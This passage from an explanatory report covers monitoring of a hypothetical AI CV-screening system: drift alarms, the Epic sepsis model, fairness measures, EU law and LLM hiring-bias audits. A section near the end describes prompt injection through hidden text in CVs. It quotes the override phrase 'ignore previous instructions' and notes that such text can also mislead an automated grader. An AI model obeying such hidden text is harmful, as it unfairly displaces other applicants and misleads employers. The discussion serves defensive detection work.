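R is the average loss, for example the rate of wrong rejections, and ε is the increase that the company will tolerate. The procedure first uses the pre-release test data to calculate an upper bound U, which R(test) is unlikely to exceed. After each new judged case, it calculates a lower bound Lₜ for R(new) and raises an alarm if Lₜ > U + ε. The lower bound comes from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a chosen probability. If the increase stays within ε, the probability of any false alarm is therefore at most δ, however long the monitoring lasts. The company chooses δ beforehand, for example 5%.

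The guarantee requires independent cases and a loss with a fixed maximum, but the data may keep drifting in any way. It also requires correct answers for at least some new cases, though the answers may arrive late.

The company could use a variant with an absolute threshold to test whether the rate of wrong rejections has passed the acceptable limit of 10%. If the true rate is 11%, an ordinary one-off test at the 5% level needs about 2,650 re-reviewed qualified applicants for a 50% chance of confirming the breach. By a rough calculation, a test that permits constant checking needs nearly three times as many, which would take seven to eight months at 1,000 a month.

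The test can be slow to detect a late rise in the rate because, for drifting data, it follows the average since monitoring began. If the rate is 8% for a year and then rises to 11%, the average takes another two years to reach 10%. To get around this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and stopping at the first alarm from any of them. With a new test each month and δ at 5%, false alarms come at least 20 months apart on average. The 2023 paper *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* develops another method for detecting such changes and shows that the expected delay shrinks as the harm grows.

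The number of cases people have judged still limits monitoring. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) keeps the control over false alarms and draws on prediction-powered inference, a technique that combines a second model's guesses for many cases with correct answers for a few. The company could have a language model judge all 50,000 applications a month and use the human reviews to correct for its errors. How many reviews this saves depends on how accurate the guesses are. If the second model fails on foreign diplomas as the first does, it will add little.

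A sequential test suits decisions where the company must be able to defend its evidence, such as suspending the service at 40 employers. A CUSUM chart is quicker, so it suits early warning, where a false alarm leads only to some extra reviews.

### How well drift alarms predict a loss of accuracy

Experiments suggest that drift in the inputs doesn't reliably mean worse results, so the company probably can't use drift detection to save most of its reviewing hours. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and then tested it on distorted ones. Every distortion clearly changed the inputs, but only shifting the digit within the frame, arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye, consistently raised the error rate by more than the tolerated 10 points.

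They also examined an established method that raises an alarm whenever the data stop looking like independent draws from one source. It behaved almost identically under a harmless slow drift and a very harmful one. Its evidence of change could even fade after a while, as the new situation became normal.

*Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) studied models that keep learning from a stream of data, and found a significant correlation between the number of correct drift alarms and the model's error in 14 of 29 configurations. Surprisingly, more correct alarms went with a higher error in 12 of those 14. One plausible reason is that such models commonly discard part of what they have learned after each alarm, so several alarms for one drift make them start again several times.

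The finding is only a correlation. The experiment also counted an alarm as correct even if it came up to 200 cases before the drift, and a different way of counting noticeably changed the result. The finding concerns systems that respond to alarms automatically, whereas at the CV-screening company a person investigates first. Still, it is a reason not to retrain the system every time an input measure crosses its limit. Singh's study can't settle the question because it measured alarms, not accuracy.

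### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals learned about many of these problems from a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The tool recalculates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction tool on their own hospital's records and published the result in June 2021. The records covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without, which is 0.5 for guessing. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83,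 but the researchers found 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of stays (6,971) and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had or developed sepsis, so staff had to examine eight of them to find one case. The alerts identified 183 patients, or 7% of all sepsis cases, who had not received antibiotics in time.

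This gap could have arisen without any drift. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes and dated its onset to when clinicians intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that definition by recognising patients whom doctors are already treating. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after the intervention. One team member said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but addressed a different question. The CV-screening company would make a similar mistake if it counted an applicant as qualified whenever a recruiter who had seen her score invited her to interview.

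The same model's inputs changed when COVID-19 reached US hospitals. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, even though there were 35% fewer patients. Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained. The study did not measure accuracy, and the alerts may have been right, since hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker. A chart of daily alerts would have shown immediately that something had changed, but not whether the model had become less accurate.

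Later evaluations confirmed the weak results, though performance varied. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies with 922,754 cases and found an AUC of 0.65. Almost all of the variation between the studies reflected real differences rather than chance. A study of nine hospitals, reported in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model performed worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses.

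Epic had begun work on a replacement in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. The new version, released in 2022, uses an international consensus definition of sepsis, and hospitals can tune it to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it performed better than the first version at every site.

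Staff still had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. The AUC over the whole hospital stay was lower, between 0.72 and 0.83, when the researchers assessed every score separately instead of one result per visit. In August 2025, four years after the first critical study, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

Measured accuracy can mislead once staff act on a system's output. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated a model that never changed while doctors increasingly treated the patients it flagged. Because treatment prevented many of the predicted events, correct warnings looked like false alarms. When the probability of treatment rose by 0.16, the measured share of correct alerts was about 65% too low. The paper's proposed correction needs a reliable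 estimate of how well the treatment works.

The bias can also make a model look better than it is. Wong and colleagues warn that alerts may have prompted doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that define sepsis in the data. The same probably happens in recruitment, because a recruiter who has seen a high score is likely to read the CV more favourably. Reviewers who judge applications without seeing the scores avoid this problem.

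### Thresholds for individual employers

One threshold may not suit every customer. The new sepsis model detected 60% of sepsis cases at a threshold score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another. The CV-screening company therefore needs a separate alarm for each employer, as specified in its risk register, although the monthly sample limits what those alarms can do.

The sample of 2,000 rejected CVs contains 50 per employer, and reviewers should normally find one qualified applicant in each 50. If the alarm goes off at five qualified applicants, the binomial distribution gives an employer with no fault about a 0.3% chance of triggering it in any month, or about one false alarm every eight months across all 40 employers.

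In the earlier example, an employer's unusual application form causes 75 wrong rejections a month instead of 20, so 7.5% of its 1,000 rejected applicants are qualified. The reviewers find five or more of them in about one month out of three. Detecting the fault therefore takes three months on average, during which the system wrongly rejects 165 more people than usual. The logged scores could reveal the fault sooner, but only if the form changed many scores and not just those of the 55 additional people it harms each month.

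## Detecting bias while the system is in use

The alarms described so far treat all applicants as one population, so they can miss harm to a small group. Suppose that members of one ethnic minority make up 2% of applicants in the invented example, or 1,000 of the 50,000 a month. One in five of them is qualified, the same proportion as among everyone else, and the system initially shortlists 20% of them. Then the supplier changes the underlying language model, and the group's shortlist rate falls to 15% while the rate for everyone else stays at 20%. The overall rate falls only from 20% to 19.9%.

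The group has lost 50 of its 200 places a month. At the usual error rate, 184 of the 200 went to qualified people. If the losses fall evenly across qualified and unqualified people, the system now rejects 46 more qualified people from the group, and the group's rate of wrong rejections rises from 8% to 31%. Across all applicants, wrong rejections rise from 800 to 846. The overall rate is then about 8.5%, still below the 9% alarm threshold, so the company will notice the problem only if it compares groups.

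### Three measures of fairness, and why they conflict

The selection-rate ratio divides one group's shortlist rate by another's. Here it is 15/20, or 0.75. The company can calculate it without knowing who is qualified, but because the ratio leaves out qualifications, it cannot show whether the system is wrong or the groups differ.

The difference in false rejection rates is the gap between two groups in the share of qualified people the system rejects. In the example, it is 31% minus 8%, or 23 percentage points. This measures the harm itself, but someone has to judge who was qualified.

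Calibration by group requires that people with the same score are equally likely to be qualified, whichever group they belong to.

A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on the others. For example, groups A and B each have 100 applicants, of whom 50 are qualified in A and 20 in B. The system gives everyone a high or a low score. In both groups, 80% of high scorers and 5% of low scorers are qualified, so the scores are calibrated. This means that 60 people in A and 20 in B have high scores. An employer that shortlists all high scorers gets the result in the first row. The other rows show what happens if it also shortlists randomly chosen low scorers from B.

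| Shortlisted from B | Selection-rate ratio, B to A | Qualified people rejected, A and B | Qualified among those shortlisted, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 high scorers | 0.33 | 4% and 20% | 80% and 80% |
| The same 20 and 40 low scorers | 1.00 | 4% and 10% | 80% and 30% |
| The same 20 and 60 low scorers | 1.33 | 4% and 5% | 80% and 24% |

Mathematicians have proved that a calibrated score can give two groups equal error rates only if the groups contain the same share of qualified people or the score is perfect. Even a perfect score would leave the selection rates here at 50% and 20%. The employer also could not lawfully adopt the second or third policy routinely, because EU law allows preferential treatment by ethnic origin only under strict conditions.

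A provider therefore has to choose the measure that fits the harm. In hiring, the harm is that a qualified person loses an interview, so the provider should judge bias by the difference in false rejection rates and use the selection-rate ratio as a quick first check. In credit, calibration matters more because lenders use scores to set interest rates. If 5% of one group and 10% of another default at the same score, the first group pays more interest than its risk justifies. The lender should also monitor approval rates, because it can check calibration only for people who received a loan.

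In medical triage, the most serious error is giving an emergency patient low priority, so a hospital should compare the share of emergencies the system misses in each group. Equal selection rates across groups would be a poor aim, because 80-year-olds have more heart attacks than 20-year-olds.

### The four-fifths rule and EU law

American federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978. Under this rule, they generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the most successful group's rate. The 0.75 in the example is below that threshold.

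EU law sets no such threshold. Its equality directives prohibit direct discrimination, in which an employer treats someone worse because of a protected characteristic. They also prohibit indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify it as an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Statistics can help a claimant establish a presumption of discrimination, which the employer must then rebut. A requirement to speak fluent Dutch may be lawful for a job on a Dutch telephone helpline even if it produces a ratio of 0.6.

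A good ratio does not protect the company either. In the earlier example, the system rejected 40 women a month because they had taken maternity leave. If half of all applicants are women, those rejections lower the shortlist rate for women by 0.16 percentage points. The ratio is still 0.99, but each of the 40 women may have a claim.

The rule is also unreliable for small groups. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) criticises fixed thresholds for treating a group of 10 people like one of 10,000. One employer in the example receives about 25 applications a month from the minority and would shortlist five on average without bias. Chance alone would reduce that to three or fewer in 23% of months, which puts the ratio below 0.8. If all 40 employers were unbiased and tested monthly, the rule would still flag about nine of them every month. It would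 flag an employer whose true shortlisting rate for the minority had fallen to 15% in only 47% of months.

Ferrara and colleagues describe the rule as a limit of 0.2 on the difference between selection rates. That is a different test, and a much weaker one when few people are selected. With a normal shortlist rate of 20%, the difference would reach 0.2 only if the system shortlisted nobody from the group.

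Results close to any threshold can depend on how a computer rounds numbers. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reran fairness audits of the same models under different numerical settings. Pass-or-fail verdicts changed in six of the 17 cases where the margin of error included the threshold, and in none of the other 43. The company should therefore record the margin of error with every ratio and treat a narrow pass as undecided.

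### How many people a reliable comparison needs

Two choices determine the sample size. The significance level is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, here 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a real change, here 80%. If the normal shortlist rate p₀ is known and the group's new rate is p₁, the number of group members needed is approximately

n = (1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₀ − p₁)²

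For a fall from 20% to 15%, this gives about 470 members of the group, and 400 to 500 is a sensible range for planning. One employer, with 25 members of the group a month, needs 16 to 20 months to detect the fall. The provider, with 1,000 a month from all 40 employers, needs about two weeks. If everyone waited for a single employer to find the fault, the group would lose more than 900 places across all the employers before the alarm, compared with about 25 if the provider monitored the combined data.

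These figures are for one planned test. A company that checks many groups every month also has to limit false alarms, as it does for its other measures.

Reading CVs can detect bias from fewer people. Suppose reviewers judge 100 randomly chosen members of the group, of whom about 20 are qualified. The company investigates if the system rejected five or more of those 20. This happens by chance about 2% of the time at the normal error rate of 8%, and 79% of the time if the error rate is 31%. At three minutes per CV, the work takes five hours. The random sample in the monitoring plan cannot replace this check, because its 2,000 rejected CVs include only about 40 from the group, of whom normally just one is qualified.

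The small number is enough because the gap is large. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit method for clinical risk models, aims to detect a five-point gap in error rates. In its simulations, power was 73% with 8,000 patients per group and 88% with 12,000. The median group in its data had 308 patients, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30. An audit of groups this small could easily miss a five-point gap, so finding no significant difference is very weak evidence that the model treats the groups equally.

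Some groups are too small for any significance test to detect bias. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a system rejects 90% of people overall, a group must have at least 35 members for the result to be significant, even if the system rejects all of them. At the example's rejection rate of 80%, a similar calculation gives about 17. For groups with fewer than 30 people in any category, such as "shortlisted", Ferrara and colleagues replace the usual formula with a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values however little data there is. One employer would need this method for about six months, until it had shortlisted 30 members of the minority.

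### How pooling hides bias at one employer

Pooling makes a fault that affects every employer easier to find, but it can hide one that affects a single employer. Suppose one of the 40 stops shortlisting people from the group. The pooled number shortlisted falls only from 200 to 195 a month, a rate of 19.5%, and the ratio is 0.98, close enough to 1 to raise no concern. But if that employer's true rate were still 20%, the chance of it shortlisting none of 25 people would be 0.4%. After a second month with nobody shortlisted, coincidence is very unlikely to be the explanation.

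Biases in opposite directions can also cancel out. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that the wording of a job advertisement strongly affects how models treat applicants. Inclusive language led models to favour non-White candidates over White ones, while phrases about "cultural fit" put non-White candidates at a disadvantage. If half of the employers use each kind of wording, the pooled ratio could be exactly 1.

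Pooling can even hide a disadvantage that exists at every employer, an effect statisticians call Simpson's paradox. For example, one employer might shortlist 40% of other applicants and 30% of the group, while a second shortlists 10% and 5%. If other applicants divide equally between the two, 25% of them are shortlisted overall. If 80 of every 100 people in the group apply to the first employer and 20 to the second, 24 are shortlisted at the first and one at the second, which is also 25%.

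The remedy is to compare people within each employer before adding up the results. The group would have had 80 × 0.4 + 20 × 0.1 = 34 successes at the other applicants' rates, but it had 25. The CV-screening company should calculate this expected number every month for all 40 employers together and keep a running total for each employer. The same method works for occupations and countries.

### Finding out who belongs to a group

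All these comparisons require the company to know who belongs to which group, and CVs seldom state ethnicity, religion or disability.

The simplest method is to ask applicants which demographic group they belong to, in a voluntary question on a separate page that neither the recruiter nor the scoring software can see. If half of them answer, the provider needs about four weeks instead of two to collect enough cases. More seriously, people who expect discrimination may be the least willing to answer, so the figures can miss those whom the system treats worst.

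Applicants may trust an outsider more. A university or statistical office could hold the answers under codes, receive the system's decisions under the same codes and return only totals. Neither the employers nor the company would then learn any individual's ethnicity.

Software can also guess group membership from names, but its errors matter most for small groups. Suppose it recognises 80% of the minority's members and mislabels only 1.6% of everyone else. Each month, it correctly labels 800 people as minority members and wrongly labels 784 others. Their combined shortlist rate is 17.5%, halfway between the two groups' true rates, and the ratio of 0.87 looks acceptable. The company needs about 1,950 labelled people, or five weeks of data, to detect this smaller gap. Guessing ethnicity from photographs would be riskier, since Article 5 of the AI Act bans systems that use individuals' biometric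 data to deduce their race. The ban does exempt the labelling of lawfully acquired biometric datasets.

A company can test for bias without personal data by using test applications. It writes pairs of invented CVs that differ in one trait, such as the name, a foreign diploma or a year of parental leave, and compares the system's decisions. It can finish the test in a day. But the company has to guess which trait matters, because a test of names will not reveal that the system undervalues a foreign diploma. Invented CVs also cannot show how many real applicants a fault affects.

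### When a company may process sensitive data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets stricter rules for special-category data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so the company can compare men with women, or older with younger applicants, under the GDPR's ordinary rules. Ethnic origin guessed from a name probably counts as special-category data, because the EU Court of Justice has applied the stricter rules to data that reveal a sensitive trait indirectly.

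Organisations may process special-category data only under one of the exceptions in Article 9 of the GDPR. One exception is explicit consent, but it must be freely given, and a jobseeker may fear that refusing will count against her. Another allows processing for reasons of substantial public interest if a law provides for it.

Under the AI Act, providers and deployers may process special-category data "exceptionally" and only if strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Article 10(5) originally allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems. As Orrick explains, the Digital Omnibus added Article 4a, which extends the permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models. All of them must meet the GDPR's requirements and six further conditions, which Osborne Clarke reproduce in their marked-up text.

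| Condition in Article 4a(1) | What the invented company might do |
|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | Run test applications first and record what they could not show |
| (b) Limits on re-use, with state-of-the-art security and pseudonymisation | Store the answers under codes, apart from the CVs |
| (c) Strict, documented control of access | Name two analysts and log every use |
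| (d) No transfer to other parties and no access by them | Exchange totals only |
| (e) Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Set a deletion date before collecting anything |
| (f) Written reasons why the processing was strictly necessary | Add the reasons to its GDPR records |

Condition (d) complicates both pooling and the use of a trusted third party. An employer that collects answers under Article 4a cannot send them to the provider, but it can calculate totals and send those. If a total is so small that it could identify someone, the employer should combine several months. An outside institution would probably have to collect the answers directly from applicants under another exception, such as consent. It is also unclear whether "other parties" includes a software company that processes data on an employer's behalf.

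A second uncertainty is whether Article 4a covers a provider's monitoring of a high-risk system in use. For providers, the article refers to the bias checks in Article 10(2), which concern training, validation and testing data. A provider can argue that last month's applications become test data when it uses them to test the system. The paragraph on deployers has no such reference, so the 40 employers have the clearer right to check for bias in daily use, although each has too few cases on its own. That paragraph also states that it creates no duty to look for bias, but the provider's duty under Article 10 remains.

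One objection to Article 4a is that a company has to compile a record of applicants' ethnicity to prove that its system ignores ethnicity. Someone could steal or misuse that record, which could harm the people the check is meant to protect. The opposite objection is that the safeguards hinder independent auditors, who count as other parties, and that the deletion rule forces a company to collect new data to find out whether a corrected bias has returned. The first objection is a good reason to start with test applications and selection rates by sex and age, but it is weaker once those checks have raised a suspicion of bias that only real data can confirm or rule out.

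### What audits of language models in hiring have found

Researchers have used test applications to study discrimination by human employers for decades, and now use them to test language models too. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles for real American job advertisements. The profiles in each pair differed only in the name, one typical of Black Americans and the other of White Americans. The model had to answer yes or no to offering the candidate a telephone interview.

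Only pairs in which the model accepted one candidate and rejected the other show a difference in treatment. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The difference of 510 is 2.12% of all pairs. A large field experiment with human employers had found a within-employer gap of 1.6 percentage points. Among models released since 2024, none significantly favoured White names and nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, though two of those nine results are no longer significant after correcting for testing 14 models. Ten of the 12 newer models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.80 points, while GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points.

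Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias has reversed between generations of models. The results for newer models are consistent enough to take seriously, but the comparison includes only one model from the older generation, and every model received the same short prompt.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for every combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. They asked five models to estimate a salary for each version, both in the role of an ordinary recruiter and in the role of a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for men than for women, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Differences between ethnic groups were less consistent.

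The male and female versions differed in wording as well as in names and pronouns, with men described as "decisive", for example, and women as "empathetic". Keita and colleagues therefore ran a further experiment on 300 CVs to separate the effect of wording from that of names, titles and pronouns. Male-coded wording raised the estimate in all eight cases. A male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four, where they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. Removing names from CVs would therefore leave much of this bias in place.

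Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) show in *AgentFairBench* how easily an auditor can mistake noise for bias. In a first draft, they compared the spread between the scores of six groups with the difference between two runs of the same case. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they took for a substantial disparity. But the range of six random numbers is on average 2.25 times the difference between two, so nearly all of the apparent effect came from comparing six scores with two. After correcting this, they analysed 7,909 decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage and found a small effect in hiring, where names typical of White men scored lowest. The effect was between 0.16 and 0.31 of the standard deviation between repeated runs.

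The choice of test also affects the result. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a preregistered study by Vohra and Ravikiran in which none of 36 planned comparisons by name remained significant after correction. Asking the model to rate applicants instead of ranking them changed the results about as much as the names did. Tonneau and colleagues used 14.8 million prompts and found that different signals of the same identity can lead to opposite conclusions about bias. Averages may also mislead. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examines the CV summaries that models write before a hiring decision and looks for name effects at the extremes, which aggregate comparisons miss but which matter in a system that shortlists only the top 20%.

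The CV-screening company therefore cannot learn from published audits whether its own product is biased. These audits mostly use American names and job advertisements, and the newest model that Gao and colleagues tested dates from April 2026. The company should run its complete system, with its own prompts and real advertisements, on names and diplomas from each of its five countries, and repeat the test whenever the language model changes. If 5.8% of pairs get different answers, as with GPT-3.5-turbo, testing about 1,000 pairs gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 2.1 percentage points. To design the test, the company could use the guidelines, datasets and tools that Punzi and colleagues point to from FINDHR, an EU research project on discrimination in recruitment software.

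If the test reveals a bias, telling the model to be fair may not remove it. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which simple anti-bias instructions stopped working once the prompts contained realistic detail. Gaps in interview rates then reached 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. EU law also protects White and male applicants against such treatment.

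### The draft European standard on bias

CEN and CENELEC are preparing a standard on managing bias, prEN 18283. Davenport, who convenes the working group responsible, outlined it in June 2025 in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. The outline has chapters that explain how bias appears in AI systems and datasets, give examples, and set requirements for managing bias, with links to risk and quality management.

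In February 2026, ETUC reported that the drafters were still making adjustments after a three-day workshop in Delft and aimed to submit the text to the Commission by 15 June, before the public enquiry. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité still listed it as under development in July. DIN, Germany's standards body, now sells an English draft dated November 2026. Until the final version appears, a provider can consult ISO/IEC TS 12791, a 2024 international technical specification on treating unwanted bias. *Standardised bias?*, a critical article on the European standards bodies, stresses that technical specifications are not full standards and questions whether standardisation is a feasible and legitimate way to protect fundamental rights.

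The draft's scope partly supports that doubt. According to ETUC, the draft addresses bias that the provider or deployer did not intend. The wording on DIN's project page is slightly broader, since it "includes" bias that is unwanted under the provider's or deployer's specifications. If an employer deliberately asks for an uninterrupted career, the system will disadvantage many mothers as specified, and a provider could follow the standard without examining that criterion. Discrimination law would still apply to the criterion, so the company should test the effect of employers' criteria as well as its own model's errors.

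## Detecting behaviour nobody planned for

The CV-screening company now has alarms for wrong rejections, drift and bias because it entered those risks in its register, but it cannot set an alarm for a fault that nobody has imagined. This gap is serious for systems built on language models, which read and write free text and can fail in ways that a scoring formula cannot.

Suppose the hypothetical system also writes a one-sentence reason for each of its 50,000 scores a month. It might attribute a low score to a two-year career break that appears nowhere in the applicant's CV. If she was unqualified anyway, the rate of wrong rejections stays at 8% and triggers no alert. But the employer now holds a false statement about her and may repeat it if she asks for an explanation.

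Rao and colleagues report that participants in the NIST workshops named the "streetlight effect", the tendency to search where data are easy to get, as an obstacle to monitoring. At this company the easy data are scores and timestamps, and nobody has to read the reasons.

### Text hidden in CVs

Applicants hid text in CVs for years before anyone measured how often they did it. They may use white text on a white background or a font too small to see, but software that extracts the text still picks it up. When the aim is to influence a language model, this is called prompt injection. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment software company hireEZ and found such text in about 1%. At that rate, the invented company would receive about 500 of these CVs a month.

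More than 90% of the CVs with hidden text contained no instruction to the model, only lists of skills or made-up experience. That explains why general-purpose detectors, which mostly look for commands such as "ignore previous instructions", did poorly. Of the three that Zhang and colleagues tested, one found 7% of the CVs with hidden text and another found 5%. The third found 87%, but fewer than one in 100 of the CVs it flagged contained hidden text.

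Zhang and colleagues built two detectors. One checks font sizes and colours and passes suspicious passages to a language model. The other compares a picture of the page with the extracted text. For 50,000 CVs a month, the first would cost about $5 and the second about $670.

Hidden text does not always improve an applicant's rank. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) added self-promotional sentences that claimed no new qualifications. These sentences reliably improved an applicant's rank when candidates were of similar quality and few used them, but the advantage collapsed once many did. When quality varied, the sentences occasionally lifted a weaker candidate above a stronger one. If an employer interviews a fixed number of people, a candidate who gains an interview this way takes it from someone else.

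The company can add a check for hidden text now that it knows about the problem. To find problems it does not know about, it has to review outputs without relying on a fixed list of faults.

### Reading outputs at random

The simplest method is to have people read a random sample and write down anything that seems wrong. Reviewers already read 2,500 CVs a month under the monitoring plan. After judging each applicant, they could check the system's reason against the CV. This order keeps the reason from influencing their judgement. Reading another 500 CVs would take 25 hours and bring the sample to 3,000.

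Suppose they find no invented reason in those 3,000. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in n random outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is approximately p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three. For 3,000 outputs it gives 0.1%, so up to 50 applicants a month could still be receiving invented reasons. To lower that limit to five applicants, reviewers would have to read 30,000 outputs, which takes 1,500 hours.

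Drug safety specialists use the rule of three when a trial finds no case of a side effect, and it also applies to subgroups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. An average employer contributes 75 of the 3,000 outputs, so its upper limit is 3/75, or 4%. For its 1,250 applications, that is again 50 people. All 50 invented reasons could therefore occur at one employer.

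The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they see, but they can easily miss a plausible invented reason, such as a career break, when they are tired. If they notice only half of the invented reasons, the limit doubles to 100 applicants a month. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before drawing any conclusion from zero events.

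### Reading where faults are likely

Reviewers find more faults if they read the outputs most likely to contain them. The company could have software mark every reason that mentions a date or an employer absent from the CV. Suppose it marks 1,000 outputs a month, including 40 of the 50 invented reasons. Reviewers who read 500 of the marked outputs a month would find about 20 invented reasons. If they read 500 outputs a month chosen at random, they would find about one every two months.

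The 20 cases help the company repair the system, but their share of the outputs read overstates how often the system invents reasons. That share is 4%, and 4% of 50,000 would be 2,000 invented reasons a month, 40 times the true number. The company has to estimate the marked and unmarked outputs separately. Twenty cases in half of the marked outputs imply about 40 in all of them. For the other 49,000 outputs, the company needs the random sample. If that sample contains no cases, then by the rule of three there could be up to 50 more. The company can then report about 40 cases in the marked outputs and a possible total of about 90.

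Zhang and colleagues used this kind of weighting to check their detectors on 62,029 CVs.

| Result of the two detectors | CVs | Checked by hand | Confirmed | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flagged the CV | 517 | 100 | 100 | 517 |
| Only the font and colour check flagged it | 276 | 100 | 60 | 166 |
| Only the picture comparison flagged it | 85 | 85 | 41 | 41 |
| Neither flagged it | 61,151 | 100 | 0 | 0, with an upper limit of about 1,800 |

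The last row, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that missed cases are rare, is weak evidence because finding no cases in 100 CVs is still consistent with a rate of 3%. The detectors could therefore have missed more than twice as many CVs as the roughly 724 they correctly flagged. Zhang and colleagues allow for this by calling their overall figure of 1% a lower bound.

Any filter also depends on someone's idea of what a fault looks like, so targeted reading, like the extra sampling near the cut-off, can supplement the random sample but not replace it.

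### Automatic graders

A second language model could compare all 50,000 reasons with the CVs. Such a grader makes mistakes too, so people have to check a sample of its verdicts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the share of outputs a grader flags is generally a biased estimate of the true rate. They correct it with a formula from 1978:

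true rate = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the share of reasons the grader flags, q₁ (sensitivity) is the share of invented reasons it flags, and q₀ (specificity) is the share of sound reasons it passes.

Suppose 250 of 50,000 reasons a month are invented (0.5%), and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. It flags 225 of the invented reasons and 995 sound ones, which together are 2.44% of the total, nearly five times the true rate. Correcting for the grader's error rates gives (0.0244 − 0.02)/0.88 = 0.5%, the true rate.

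But the company can only estimate the specificity from a sample. If people check 1,000 sound reasons, the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points. With an estimate of 97.6% instead of 98%, the formula gives 23 invented reasons a month, and with 98.4% it gives about 475. For rare faults, a grader is therefore much more useful for choosing what people should read than for estimating the number of faults. People who read the 1,220 flagged reasons would find 225 invented ones, compared with about six in a random sample of the same size.

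Lee and colleagues show that their correction stays valid when the mix of cases changes, if the grader's error rates depend only on whether an output is correct. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this condition can fail when the model being graded changes. He measures a grader's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. On biology exam questions, the same grader scored 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Using one set of error rates for both models produced a confident result in favour of the worse model. The company should therefore have people recheck its grader whenever the underlying model changes.

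Graders also check mainly for the faults described in their instructions. If a grader reads the extracted text of a CV, hidden text that misleads the system it is checking can mislead the grader too.

### Complaints, overrides and unusual concentrations

Applicants and recruiters may describe a fault before the company has a name for it. Software can group complaints and recruiters' comments on overrides by meaning, without fixed categories, and a person can then read each new group. If nine recruiters at six employers write that the reason "doesn't match the CV", the software groups their comments even though the complaint form has no such option.

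Grouping works only on what people report, and if an invented reason sounds convincing, nobody will complain or override the system. Protecting users' privacy also makes fine distinctions harder to see, a trade-off for which Rao and colleagues cite the developers of Clio. The AI company Anthropic uses Clio to summarise how people use its chatbot, but the tool cannot establish what a user intended.

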